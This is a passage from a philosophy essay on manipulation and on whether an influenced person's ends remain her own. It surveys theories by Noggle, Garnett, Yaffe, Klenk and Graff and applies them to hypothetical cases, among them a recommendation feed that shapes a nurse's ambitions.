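Robert Noggle has developed probably the most persuasive definition of manipulation. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996) he argued that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is on what is less relevant to the choice. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. Under this definition the cigarette packet is not manipulative, because a smoker who comes to feel as much fear as smoking deserves has moved closer to the ideal.

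Nagging and peer pressure, however, don't obviously trick anyone. Noggle's 2025 "Mistake Account" treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. It covers these cases on the grounds that pressure works through akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, which is also a mistake. But pressure probably doesn't always work this way. A father who buys his child a phone to stop the nagging may judge, correctly, that a quiet house is worth the price.

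Cohen argues that even the trickier kinds of manipulation need not involve a mistake. He describes a beggar who follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, and only then approaches the father, who is in no hurry, already has his hand in his pocket and wants to set his children an example. The father gives money, which accords with his values, and he feels nothing inappropriate, but the beggar has manipulated him. Cohen also describes the opposite case, in which two people on a hopeless date fill the silence with careless arguments and each goes home with some badly founded beliefs, though neither has manipulated the other.

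The bigger difficulty here is saying what a mistaken end would be. A mistaken means is easy to recognise, but we usually judge whether something is a mistake by our ends. Gorin distinguishes two ideas of what reasoning is for. On the narrow idea, it helps a person achieve what she already cares about, so it does not fail when an influence replaces her most basic ends. On the wide idea, it should guide her to what there is good reason to do, whether or not she now cares about it, so an end would be mistaken if it wasn't worth having. This requires a theory of what is worth having and, as with any test of an end's content, implanting a noble end would not be undue influence.

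Noggle's own standard for desires is less demanding. As Cohen reports it, a desire is faulty if the person's beliefs do not support it. Applied to ends, this standard identifies two kinds of mistake people make. An end can rest on a false belief about its object. Mara might want an audience because she imagines that 50,000 followers would know her the way her patients do. An end can also take up more of a person's life than she thinks it deserves. Mara might miss her sister's wedding to film a clip, and be ashamed of what she had come to care about. In both cases a friend could point out the mistake in terms Mara accepts. But a thorough enough device would meet this standard, as it meets those of approval and coherence, by supplying the supporting beliefs too.

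Noggle accepts a similar result for therapy. He says that a psychologist who conditions a patient to want what she already believes she has reason to want is treating her, not manipulating her. Cohen replies that treatment can also be manipulation. In Freudian analysis, the therapist lets the patient transfer to him the love she once felt for a parent, and uses it to uncover what she is hiding. Even if she ends up wanting what she thinks she should, the method was a covert seduction. For Cohen, the quality of the resulting state of mind cannot determine whether someone manipulated her into it, and there is no obvious reason why it should determine whether the end she acquires is her own.

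### Pressure and the cluster view

*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, gives an early account of manipulative pressure. In its example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but he takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult, so the doctor's behaviour falls somewhere between persuasion and coercion. Manipulation can hardly consist only of pressure, since Iago manipulates Othello with very little of it, and most philosophers who discuss pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation.

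Pressure mostly changes what people do. A patient pressured into taking a pill can swallow it without thinking any better of it. A nurse whose colleagues mock her for staying late may start leaving on time and care about her patients as much as ever. Where pressure does change ends, it tends to do so indirectly, because people who play a role for years can adopt its aims. Some groups also make acceptance depend on sincere enthusiasm, so a member who hopes to stay has to try to change what she wants. But a pianist whose father forced her to practise can make playing an end of her own, so how hard someone was pushed at the beginning is a poor guide to whether the end is hers twenty years later.

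Because some manipulation works by trickery and some by pressure, we could define it as either one or the other. This would not explain what they have in common. Cohen thinks that no definition will succeed, and in *Manipulation* (2025) he treats manipulation as a cluster concept. He lists ten criteria, none of them necessary, and an influence is closer to a standard case of manipulation the more of them it meets:

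- the kind of intention behind it
- the intensity of that intention
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- whether the influencer acts for his own sake
- making the target a pawn in a grand plan
- how little influence one would expect in the situation

The image of operating a person like a machine ties these together, but Cohen denies in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025) that treating people this way always disrespects them.

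An advantage of this view is that it treats manipulation, like autonomy, as a matter of degree. But at least four of the criteria concern the influencer's purposes, and other philosophers base their whole account on the influencer's state of mind. Suppose a talent agency fitted Mara's device as part of a plan to profit from her. That would be a more typical case of manipulation than if an eccentric admirer had fitted it purely for her benefit, yet the ambition looks equally foreign to her in both cases. To judge whether someone's ends are her own, we would have to give most weight to the criteria that describe how an influence affects her control over her own mind.

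### Influence that nobody can avoid

Anyone accused of undue influence can reply that some influence was inevitable. The argument is familiar from debates about nudges, the term Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler use for subtle, non-coercive ways of steering people towards better choices. A cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. A surgeon has to say either that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation or that 10 per cent die, and if she says both, she has to start with one. Some defenders of nudges conclude that choosing the arrangement deliberately is not manipulative.

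The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with an example. Jones is riding to a job interview on a train so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He sees a rival for the same job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this particular bump. Similarly, Mara was bound to pick up ambitions from somewhere, but that doesn't mean a stranger may choose one for her and install it while she sleeps.

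This answers the excuse, but it doesn't tell us which influences are undue. The rival already wanted to reach his interview, so it is obvious what Jones took from him. A small child has few settled aims, and an aunt who steers her towards music and away from sport may not be thwarting any of them. Nor does every nudge exploit a weakness. Cohen argues that a customer who takes the salad in front of him is behaving sensibly, because he has a short lunch break and limited attention. The train example does justify asking the cafeteria manager how he chose among the arrangements open to him. He could have followed what his customers say they want to eat, or taken money from a crisp manufacturer.

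### Whether the wrong is a loss of autonomy

Some manipulation seems to increase the victim's autonomy, although many people assume that manipulation is wrong because it reduces autonomy. A teacher might trick a student into a course that opens up new careers and makes her better at examining her own assumptions. If Tonya decides after careful thought to leave an abusive partner but then wavers, Irving might manipulate her into sticking to her decision. Gorin describes a severely depressed patient whose illness makes it hard for her to act on her considered judgement. Her doctor presents the odds of a treatment selectively so that she will choose in line with that judgement.

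A defender of the autonomy explanation could say that none of these people does anything wrong. Gorin himself thinks that the doctor's manipulation isn't even slightly wrong, because the patient is not responding properly to reasons and has good reason, by her own standards, to make the choice. That is harder to accept about Irving, who would surely have done better to find an honest way of helping. The defender could more plausibly distinguish short-term from overall autonomy. Irving reduces Tonya's autonomy that evening, which counts against what he does, but increases it over the following years, which may justify him. Some people will object that it is wrong to undermine someone's autonomy now even to give her more of it later.

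The reply works for Tonya because Irving manipulates one decision in support of an end she already has. The student's case is different if she falls in love with the subject, because the end she gained from a week-long trick may last forty years. We therefore can't treat the loss as brief and outweighed by later gains. A better defence of the teacher is that the course taught her to question things, including her devotion to the subject. If it had made her devoted but unable to take criticism of the subject seriously, the extra careers would do much less to excuse him.

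Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate people has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". She argues first that manipulation doesn't take away the victim's choice, and usually depends on the victim making one. Second, she argues that an autonomous person would have no reason to reject all manipulation, since much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her best example is courtship, in which people trying to win each other's love often manipulate each other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a critic could reply that false beliefs make it harder for people to achieve their ends, which is itself a loss of autonomy, and that the manipulation lovers would agree to isn't the wrongful kind.

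Buss's first argument is much weaker for ends than for decisions, since Mara still makes all her own choices after the device has given her the ambition. Courtship is a harder case. Falling in love gives people new ends, often with the help of charm, staging and well-timed silence, and few couples conclude that their devotion to each other is not their own. Patricia Greenspan also doubts that autonomy is so central to small-scale relationships, though she accepts that it places important limits on them. Couples may see their devotion as their own partly because they usually spend years finding out what the other person is really like, and can change their minds. Someone whose lover has invented his entire character has no such opportunity while the fraud lasts.

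### Which rights protect a person's ends

Sophie Gibert's criticism is more radical. In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), she denies that anything about manipulation itself makes it wrong. According to her Reductive View, manipulation is wrong if, only if, and because it influences someone's practical reasoning, other than by providing further reasons, in a way that infringes some other right the person has against interference (quoted in full in Parmer, *Manipulation in Work and Play*, 2024). She accepts that we sometimes call these rights "autonomy rights" but says they are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously (her summary in Soziopolis, *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4*, 2023).

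Gibert relies on cases in which one person makes another's reasoning worse and, in her view, does nothing wrong. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that he will pay more for a tie afterwards. A basketball player taunts an opponent for being cautious until he starts making reckless plays. Gibert thinks that in business it is permissible to play on a negotiator's vanity but wrong to dredge up sensitive information about him so that he will be too ashamed to bargain well. Both tactics worsen his reasoning, so something else must explain the difference.

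Parmer replies that people already dispute whether such tactics are acceptable. American football penalizes unsportsmanlike conduct, for example, and some writers on negotiation reject bluffing. Even if the tactics are acceptable, manipulation could still be wrong by default, just as knocking someone unconscious is wrong by default although boxers may do it. On this account, people who join a game or a negotiation give up their claim not to be manipulated in it. Gibert had argued that this waiver would have to be mysteriously selective, since the negotiator plainly hasn't agreed to the use of his secrets. Parmer sees no mystery, because waivers are always selective. Inviting a guest into your house doesn't let him smash the furniture, and the negotiator can likewise still complain that the other side violated his privacy.

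Parmer is right about waivers, so Gibert's cases don't prove that manipulation is innocent by default. They don't prove that it is wrong by default either, and Parmer's evidence of controversy shows only that people disagree. His more damaging objection concerns another of Gibert's examples, in which Molly wants to date Tom, who is not tall. She tells him, truthfully, that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert explains what is wrong with this by appealing to a right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert has no general theory of which rights people have against interference, so she can introduce a new right whenever she needs one to explain a case.

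The gap is especially awkward for ends, because no familiar right clearly protects them. Mara's right over her own body rules out the device, but it would not rule out a method that produced the same ambition without touching her. In 2023 Farbod Akhlaghi proposed a more specific right to "revelatory autonomy", which protects people's choices about whether to have experiences that they cannot understand in advance and that will transform their core values. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025) challenges every part of his account. Even if the right exists, it seems to protect Mara better against a sister who hides her resignation letter than against someone who makes her want to resign.

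A right to mental integrity would come closer. One contribution to the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Abstracts SAP Annual Conference 2026* (2026) agrees with Gibert that bypassing or worsening someone's reasoning is not always wrong. It argues that some sales tactics are wrong purely because they cross a boundary around the mind without permission from either the person or social conventions that have moral authority. Sunstein has also proposed a legal right against manipulation. A right to mental integrity would forbid the device however it worked, but it would be much harder to apply to a feed, because people disagree about which conventions of online life have moral authority.

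### Small influences on many people

These accounts all concern what one party does to another. Claire Benn and Seth Lazar argue that this leaves out the deeper fault in automated influence, their term for using AI to analyse people's data and target them with content meant to shape their behaviour. They accept that it sometimes manipulates individuals, but they hold that manipulation is worse the more likely it is to succeed and the worse the choice it leads to. By that standard, most targeted advertising is a minor matter, because it rarely changes what a given person does, and when it does, they often just buy something different.

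The effects on a whole population can still be serious. Each person is unlikely to change, but enough people do to alter what the group does, and a fraction of a percentage point can decide an election. Benn and Lazar call this stochastic manipulation. They object mainly to the power it gives the few people who control the systems. They also think it damages democracy when citizens suspect that other people's opinions result from manipulation, even if the suspicion is exaggerated. They do think, however, that individuals have suffered a serious wrong if what a system showed them significantly changed their view of the world.

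This argument does not apply to ends without some changes. Benn and Lazar say that undermining someone's decision-making power is enough for manipulation, and they define that power roughly as the ability to choose among one's options in ways that advance one's goals. Software could change a person's goals and leave this ability intact. Their claim that individuals have little at stake also draws mainly on shopping and voting, and a new ambition can affect a person's life far more than a purchase does.

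Their structural point is easier to extend. Suppose a country has 300,000 nurses, and a video platform gives one in 500 of them an ambition like Mara's, so 600 leave to make videos. None of them can tell whether she would have left anyway, and a court would have trouble finding anyone with a complaint. The country would still have good reason to ask why a company that wanted more viewing time had so much influence over what nurses hoped to do with their lives.

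### Losing an end without being wronged

These critics mainly dispute what makes manipulation wrong. Even if they are right, a person's end may be less her own without anyone having wronged her. Mara's hospital might close simply because the local population had shrunk, and she might come to love whatever work was left. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* argues that technology without intentions can manipulate people, provided that an injustice explains how they behave. If the closure involves no injustice, then on that account nothing has manipulated Mara. We can still reasonably ask whether she would have cared for the new work if she could have kept the old.

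Someone can also wrong a person without making her ends any less her own. Mara's friend might have read her diary to find out which arguments would work on her. That would violate her privacy, but she could still check the arguments, and she might want the audience just as much after learning about the diary. Or someone might try to implant an ambition in her and fail, which would wrong her but leave her ends unchanged. An apology might settle her complaint against the friend. If a device had given her the ambition, she would still have it after an apology, and she would also need time and help to find out whether she wanted to keep it.

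## Whether it matters who or what did the shaping

Suppose an electrical storm, rather than a stranger with a device, had made Mara want an audience. She would have the same ambition and would have contributed just as little to it, but nobody would be to blame. On a bypassing view, the ambition would be no more her own than before, because the storm bypassed her judgement just as the device did. On a manipulator-focused view, it might be more her own, because what undermines an end is another agent's will, and no other agent was involved.

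Manipulator-focused views and bypassing views each have trouble explaining a case. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who is as gentle as Sally was. Then an electromagnetic storm over her house changes her values as Sally's were changed, and the next day she murders her neighbour. Many people who excuse Sally will want to excuse Natalie too, which is hard to explain on a manipulator-focused view because no one manipulated her. Mele's case of Ernie is difficult for bypassing views. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Earlier events in her universe determine all later ones, and she knows its laws and exact state. So she assembles a fertilised egg that will grow into Ernie, who will think carefully and then bring the event about. Diana never bypasses Ernie's judgement, since he had none when she intervened. Bernie is exactly like Ernie but came into existence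 in the ordinary way. If Ernie is less free than Bernie, as many people think, the explanation has to mention Diana.

### Values from a random machine

Xiaofei Liu, who defends a manipulator-focused view, published a more elaborate case in 2022, based on one by Derk Pereboom. Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals that a machine sends out at random. Nobody designed or controls the machine. The signals work on his senses and give him his character, values and ways of reasoning, and they prompt particular thoughts in particular situations. By chance, he thinks like an ordinary person, who responds to reasons and approves of the desires he acts on. Under the influence of the signals, Plum plans and commits the murder of a man called White.

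Philosophers had often used cases like Machine Induction against manipulator-focused views. Liu argues that Plum is responsible for the murder. In a deterministic world, ordinary people also owe their characters to causes that nobody chose, and Liu sees no relevant difference between those causes and the signals. Defenders of bypassing views therefore face a dilemma. If they excuse Plum, they must excuse everyone in a deterministic world, and so give up compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible even if determinism is true. If they hold Plum responsible, they must say the same when a manipulator sends the signals, which is the conclusion they wanted to avoid.

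De Marco replies that each half of the dilemma requires a different kind of machine. A strong machine would overwrite Plum's values suddenly and radically, so that he met Mele's condition for lacking responsibility. A bypassing view can excuse this Plum without excusing everyone in a deterministic world, because people there can still assess and revise their values. A weak machine would only prompt Plum to think, as a friend's provocative remark might. This Plum is responsible, and it is not very shocking that he would still be responsible if a person had sent the signals. The reply seems to me to answer the dilemma, though it does not show that bypassing is all that matters.

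De Marco is less sure what to conclude if a manipulator sends Plum a lifetime of weak signals that end in White's murder. We can say that the manipulator nudged Plum towards murder for decades, but it is just as accurate to say that Plum made a long series of choices that were all under his control.

De Marco also points out that a radical change need not excuse someone forever. A person may become responsible for acting on her new values once she has had a real opportunity to shed them, learn to resist them or fit them in with her other values. If the same is true of owning a value, Mara could make the ambition the storm gave her her own over the following years. But a manipulator, unlike a storm, may intervene again if she starts to lose interest in it.

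### Being subject to somebody else's will

Gideon Yaffe built a theory on this difference in 2003. He compares a prisoner whom a jailer keeps in a dark room to make him docile with a man who grows up in the same conditions by misfortune. The two may turn out equally docile. But if the prisoner had begun to develop differently, the jailer would have intervened to make him docile, while the other man would have gone on developing differently. In Yaffe's terms, a manipulator tracks the result he wants, and so leaves his victim with fewer possible lives than causes with no aim would.

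Tracking requires more than a wish to control someone. In one variation, a monarch is determined to stop anyone from rescuing the prisoner but has too little control over his servants to do so. Yaffe concludes that this monarch doesn't undermine the prisoner's freedom. Tracking also doesn't require an intention, since Yaffe allows that a robotic tutor could do it. A machine that corrected Mara whenever her interest in an audience flagged would therefore differ from the storm even if nobody had intended the result.

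Garnett thinks Yaffe is almost right but objects to his claim that manipulators limit people's options, because an option is something a person can choose, and people don't usually choose their desires and values. Garnett argues that the jailer has instead made the prisoner less likely to want anything else, and that this affects how far the prisoner is subject to another person's will.

Getting someone to do something is not enough to subject her to your will. If it were, every good salesman would subject his customers to his. Under Garnett's "conformity of wills" condition, an influencer does not subject a person to his will if she can understand that he intends to get her to do something by certain means, and would not repudiate that intention if she knew of it. Most people are happy for others to give them good reasons, so rational persuasion usually meets the condition. Hypnosis also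 meets it when a smoker hires a hypnotist to help him quit. But a religious fundamentalist might reject any attempt to reason her out of her faith, and someone who forced her to listen to atheist arguments would be subjecting her to his will, however good the arguments were.

Garnett adds that the failure to repudiate must not itself result from subjection to a foreign will. This rules out Mara's gratitude for the ambition the device gave her, because she fails to object to the intention of whoever fitted it only because he has already interfered with her. Garnett also requires that applying the condition to itself in this way give a definite answer. It may not always do so, for instance if somebody had shaped all of a person's standards since birth.

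When an influence fails the condition, three variables determine how far the person is subject to the influencer's will:

- how strongly she would repudiate his intention
- how much his influence raises the probability that she will act as he intends
- how specific the intended act is

Garnett illustrates the last of these by comparing someone who gets him to stay in his room with someone who gets him to stay in the country. He gives no formula for combining the variables, but the extremes are clear enough. Mara's device makes the ambition almost certain, whoever fitted it had a fairly specific aim, and she would be appalled by that person's intention. Her friend's influence doesn't subject her at all, as long as she is content for people to argue with her about her career.

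Garnett calls independence from foreign wills part of a good life, along with love, trust and friendship, though it can compete with them. People need enough of it, not as much as possible. Slaves, cult members and victims of domestic abuse have too little. He does not offer this account to explain when one person wrongs another.

### Two schools

Garnett's theory also has to avoid implying that parents and teachers leave nearly all adults unfree. He accepts that children are subject to foreign wills and thinks this is justified when it is in their interests. But adults still act on motives that their teachers deliberately instilled.

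Garnett answers by comparing two imaginary schools. At Indoctrination High, teachers instil beliefs and values as a fixed system that pupils act on without scrutiny and that new evidence can't shake. Enlightened College teaches provisionally, and develops its pupils' ability and motivation to criticise what they have learned so that they can revise or abandon it later.

The schools differ in how probable it is that their pupils will act on what they were taught. A closed-minded pupil who learns to value obedience at Indoctrination High will almost certainly act on that value as an adult. A graduate of Enlightened College may well have dropped it by then, and her teachers cannot reliably predict what she will conclude. The teachers' intentions also differ in how specific they are. Both sets of teachers want their pupils to believe what is true, but the staff of Indoctrination High think they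 already have the final list of truths, so in practice they intend their pupils to believe everything on it. The teachers at Enlightened College intend their pupils to believe whatever turns out to be true, which is much less specific. Garnett concludes that the graduates of Indoctrination High may fall below the level of independence that a good life requires, while those of Enlightened College do not.

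This works better for beliefs than for ends. A music school wants its pupils to love music, and that aim is not provisional. A good music school can leave them able to stop, which makes them less likely to do as their teachers hoped but doesn't make the hope any less specific. Enlightened College itself instils at least one end that its graduates will probably keep, a desire to question things. Garnett could say that this end is very general and leaves them to decide almost everything else. That seems right, but it makes the distinction between education and indoctrination a matter of degree, and many ordinary families will fall in the middle.

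A teacher could also make his pupils unpredictable by putting devices in their brains that generate beliefs at random. Garnett accepts that the pupils would be largely independent of the teacher's will, but their lives would still go badly because they would be hopelessly irrational. Plum and Natalie are in a similar position. Neither is subject to anybody, so on Garnett's theory, whatever they have lost is not their independence from other people.

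Ordinary indoctrinators have to make attitudes rigid because they can't predict what an open-minded person will do with them. Diana can predict this, so she can let Ernie revise his attitudes freely and still get exactly the action she wanted. Garnett therefore thinks Ernie has as little independence as a graduate of Indoctrination High. No real manipulator has Diana's foresight, but one that keeps adjusting to what a person does needs less of it.

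### Manipulators who die, miss or get lucky

De Marco and Cyr collect objections to the theories of Yaffe and several later writers. Many of their cases keep the victim's transformation the same and vary something about the manipulator. Suppose the psychologists who operated on Sally die immediately afterwards. Nobody is left to monitor or correct her, but she seems no freer than before, so her lack of freedom can't depend on continued monitoring. Monitoring isn't enough on its own either. In a type of case that Frankfurt made famous, a neuroscientist watches a man's brain and would intervene if the man were about to make the wrong choice, but he makes the right one unaided, and most people think he is responsible for it.

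Robyn Repko Waller holds that a person deserves less blame or praise for an action if someone else effectively intended it and brought it about by intervening. De Marco and Cyr object that this condition covers a man who eats a chocolate bar because his friend suggested it, and gives no way to distinguish him from Ernie. Waller's condition also excuses too little. Suppose Sally's other neighbour, Henry, sees her disposing of George's body, and she kills him as well. The psychologists neither intended nor foresaw this second murder, but it would have been just as unthinkable to the old Sally. Or suppose they meant to operate on a woman called Hallie but had the wrong address. Their mistake doesn't make Sally any more responsible.

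Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias look for the causal source of an action rather than relying directly on intentions. The source is roughly the earlier event that best predicts the action when that event and the circumstances vary. Suppose Ernie decides to steal something, but then a text message tells him that his sister has landed on Mars, and he is so proud that he forgets about the theft. His decision no longer predicts what he does. Diana, who designed him, would have foreseen the message and designed him differently, so her decision predicts what he does better than his own and is the source of it.

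De Marco and Cyr reply with a case in which a man called Mac is transporting a machine that rewrites people's values. His truck hits a rumble strip, a coffee cup falls on the machine's button, and the signal happens to reach Claudia, who is asleep on a passing bus. She goes home and kills her neighbour. If Mac was on his way to somebody else, the accident is too much of a fluke to be the source of the murder, so the source is Claudia's own decision. If he was on his way to Claudia, he would have changed her later anyway, so the source is probably Mac. It is hard to believe that her responsibility depends on where he was driving.

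Deery and Nahmias cite experiments that they think show ordinary judgements support their view. One study compared two cases involving a businessman. In the first, a manipulator drugs him so that he desperately wants to kill. In the second, a nut falls into his coffee, and he kills someone because he would rather do that than be scalded. De Marco and Cyr point out that the drug also changes the man much more than the nut does. The comparison therefore can't show whether people were responding to the manipulator or to the size of the change.

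Some of these objections also apply to Garnett, who says that one person gets another to do something only if the first acts so as to bring it about. The murder of Henry is not much of a problem for him if the question is about ends, because the psychologists did intend Sally to have the values that led to it. The case of the wrong address is a bigger problem. If the stranger had meant to fit his device in the nurse next door and climbed through Mara's window by mistake, he would not have intended anything for Mara, yet her ambition would hardly be more her own.

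De Marco and Cyr conclude that every existing theory has some counterintuitive implication, and that bypassing views are still viable. For ends, I think the cases point to two different losses. An end can be less a person's own because she acquired it without using her judgement and has had no real chance to revise it, as with Natalie. A person can also live too much under someone else's direction, as Ernie does, even if he has examined each of his ends and could revise any of them. Only the second loss requires a manipulator's intention. The same manipulator usually causes both, which may be why the two camps treat them as one.

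### When nobody intended the influence

Whoever fitted Mara's device at least wanted something for her, but with a recommendation feed the relevant intention is much harder to find. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff 2025) considers whether the company, its employees or the software had it. Philosophers dispute whether companies have intentions beyond those of their members, and a company's carefully controlled public statements are poor evidence of its intentions. Individual employees may not have foreseen an effect that the organisation as a whole could have foreseen, in which case none of them intended it. Ascribing intentions to software at all is highly controversial.

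Even if software has no intentions, we can still assess it by moral standards. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, argue that present AI systems can hinder people's autonomy but cannot literally respect or disrespect it, because they are not moral agents. They distinguish norms about what an agent ought to do from norms about what a thing ought to be like. A clock ought to show the right time and is defective if it doesn't, but it has no duty to do so. To work out what an AI system ought to be like, they start with the duties a person would have in a similar position. A person ought not to manipulate someone into valuing or desiring something, so an AI system ought to be one that doesn't do this. The actual duties fall on the people who design, sell, use, maintain and regulate the system.

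They don't think recommendations inherently undermine autonomy, since a listener is free to ignore a song that a music service suggests. They assign responsibility sensibly, but we still need to know which kinds of influence make a system defective.

Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls manipulation negligent influence, defining it by what manipulators fail to care about rather than what they intend. On this view, people who influence someone manipulate them unless their method reveals reasons to that person and they would have chosen a different method if it hadn't. Anything that helps a person recognise and respond to reasons counts as revealing them, including a picture or a display of emotion. A husband who sulks until he gets his way may not plan to corrupt his wife's thinking, but he can still manipulate her unintentionally because he doesn't care whether sulking helps her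 see reasons.

Klenk's paper is about people, but the test can apply to the people who run a feed. If a company chose its ranking method only because it increased viewing time, and would have kept it whether or not it helped users to see reasons for anything, the company was negligent in Klenk's sense. The test is less informative about the effect on users. Suppose Mara's friend gave her excellent arguments but would have switched to flattery if they had failed. On Klenk's account the friend manipulated her, although she heard only good arguments. Klenk accepts that manipulation and a loss of autonomy are not conceptually linked. The two often go together, because someone who chooses methods purely for their effectiveness gives the other person less chance to understand her situation.

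Jessica Pepp and colleagues try to explain manipulation without referring to the influencer's state of mind. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, they admit that this approach can count too many cases as manipulation. For example, someone's behaviour floods Daniel with a desire to get drunk and relive the excitement of an old relationship. The desire bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. To exclude such cases, Pepp and colleagues proposed a further condition in 2022, which Graff quotes. A person's or machine's behaviour manipulates someone only if it is "partly explained by its tendency to have that influence" on that person or on others relevantly like them.

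In Graff's main example, Alice uses a social media site called Sharely, where an algorithm selects posts to increase time spent on the site and clicks on advertisements. One evening it shows her photos of friends at parties. She grows dissatisfied with her own quiet evenings, and when an advertisement for concert tickets appears, she clicks on it, invites her friend Brandon and buys two tickets. The algorithm chose that sequence because users like Alice tend to click after seeing such photos, so this case meets the condition. In a variation, Brandon happens to message her about the concert while she is feeling low. His message may affect her in the same way, but he would have sent it anyway, so the effect doesn't explain why he sent it.

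The condition is necessary for manipulation but not sufficient. Mara's friend met it when she chose to use arguments partly because they tend to persuade people like Mara, but she wasn't manipulating anyone. Still, the condition separates an effect that explains why an influence exists from one that merely follows from it, without assuming that anybody wanted the effect.

### Putting people's autonomy at risk

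Graff thinks Pepp and colleagues are moving in the right direction but doubts that outsiders can apply their condition. It is often impossible to explain why a large neural network produced a particular output, and the company shouldn't escape criticism for that reason. Graff instead proposes an autonomy-risk view, modeled on negligence. On this view, influence that predictably risks undermining people's autonomy is wrong if the influencer could refrain from it, unless something outweighs this. If a housing company's carelessness brings a building down on its tenants, nobody needs to ask what the company intended. Someone who exposes workers to asbestos has put them at undue risk whether or not a particular worker develops cancer.

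On this view, autonomy has two conditions, both of which come in degrees. A person must be able to act for reasons that really count in favour of what she does, and her decisions must fit sufficiently well with her commitments, projects and plans for her life. Fake news can undermine responsiveness to reasons, because a falsehood doesn't count in favour of anything. Alice's case shows how a feed can undermine coherence. A popular concert may be a good reason to go out, but Alice had decided to spend her free evenings learning French. The feed makes her feel insecure, and while the feeling lasts, reasons to do with popularity seem unusually strong to her.

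An advertisement can cause a feeling in Alice or exploit one she already has. Graff cites an internal Facebook document, reported on by *The Australian* in 2017, according to which the company could tell from teenagers' activity when they felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements. Telling Alice why she sees an advertisement might help her judge whether it gives her a good reason to abandon her French, but she might still do so.

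One evening at a concert hardly affects Alice's autonomy, and it doesn't change her ends. If the feed diverts her night after night, she lives less and less by an end she still has. Graff suggests that she may eventually begin to question her commitment to French, and then her idea of herself as someone curious about languages. At that point the influence is affecting her ends. Most of the argument concerns the earlier stages, and Graff offers the examples to illustrate a risk, not to prove that it materialises.

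Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen object that accounts like this one assume people would have acted autonomously without the influence, but accidents of environment distort our decisions anyway. Graff replies that autonomy is a matter of degree, so the feed only has to leave people substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be. Graff also claims that feeds do this, because they respond to individual weaknesses in a way that ordinary encounters don't. This second claim needs evidence. We know asbestos is dangerous because exposed workers develop certain diseases more often than other people, and the analogy requires a comparable finding about feeds.

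Coherence also has to allow for change, and Graff accepts that autonomous people revise their plans in response to new experiences and insights. If Mara gives up a course in children's nursing to make videos, the poor fit is a reason to look at how she came to change her mind, but it can't show whether the new end is hers.

### Three verdicts on Mara's feed

Mara's feed shows her clip after clip of nurses who quit and are glad they did. The theories of Garnett, Pepp and colleagues, and Graff differ on how to judge the feed, depending on why it shows her these clips. Perhaps nurses just enjoy them, and some happen to come away wanting an audience. Perhaps nurses who want an audience also watch more, because they study other people's videos. Training the feed to increase viewing would then have favoured the clips partly because they make some nurses want an audience, without any employee knowing.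 Or perhaps executives want more people to make videos and have ordered that the feed encourage them.

| Why the feed shows the clips | Garnett: is Mara subject to a foreign will in wanting an audience? | Pepp and colleagues: could this be manipulation into wanting one? | Graff: has the company acted wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses enjoy them, and the ambition is a by-product | No | No | Yes, if it could foresee the risk and avoid it |
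| The ambition itself increases viewing, but nobody knows | No, unless software can have a will | Yes | Yes, if it could foresee the risk and avoid it |
| Executives want more people to make videos | Yes, to some degree | Yes | Very probably |

Garnett's verdict depends on what somebody intended. In the first two versions, the company intends Mara to keep watching, and she may be subject to its will in that respect, but nobody is trying to make her want an audience. When executives are trying to do that, her subjection may still be slight. Their aim is vague, and if the feed changes the ambitions of only one nurse in 500, it does little to raise the probability of such a change for most nurses. It might raise that probability considerably for Mara, who already wanted recognition.

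For Pepp and colleagues, the important difference is between the first version and the second, although Mara might see exactly the same clips in both and be unable to tell them apart. The company might be able to, by checking whether the system still favours the clips when it is not rewarded for extra viewing by nurses who have become ambitious. Graff can criticise the company without that result, as long as the company had good grounds to expect the risk.

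I find Garnett's answer to the second version the hardest to accept. If the system responds to any loss of interest by showing Mara whatever revives the ambition, it acts much like Yaffe's robotic tutor, and she is less likely to drift away from her new end than she would be after a storm. That matters to her whether or not anybody planned it. In the first version, the feed keeps her watching but has no tendency to restore the ambition itself, since it would show her clips about gardening if she began to prefer those.

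So whether the feed reduces Mara's autonomy is a separate question from whether anyone has wronged her, as with the hospital closure. Her autonomy depends on what the influence did to her, and the source matters to it mainly because some sources continue to influence her. Whether anyone has wronged her depends on what other people knew or should have known, and what they could have done differently. If nobody could have predicted the feed's effect on nurses when the company first released it, Mara might have lost some of her autonomy without having a complaint against anyone. She would have a complaint if the company's own researchers later reported the effect and the company changed nothing. On Graff's view, a colleague who watched the same clips and remained as fond of nursing as ever would also have a complaint, because the company had exposed her to the same risk.

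## Ends shaped by narrow options, advertising and scores

Nobody who closed Mara's hospital was trying to change what she wanted. Suppose the only work she can get now is making health videos from home, and after a year she loves having an audience and hardly thinks about the wards. Her love of an audience would be an adaptive preference, formed by adjusting to the options she had. Advertising and scores can also change what people care about without anyone arguing them into it, and a score can do so without anyone intending it. This is often not sinister, because everyone's ends depend partly on what was available, what was for sale and what other people measured.

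### The fox and the grapes

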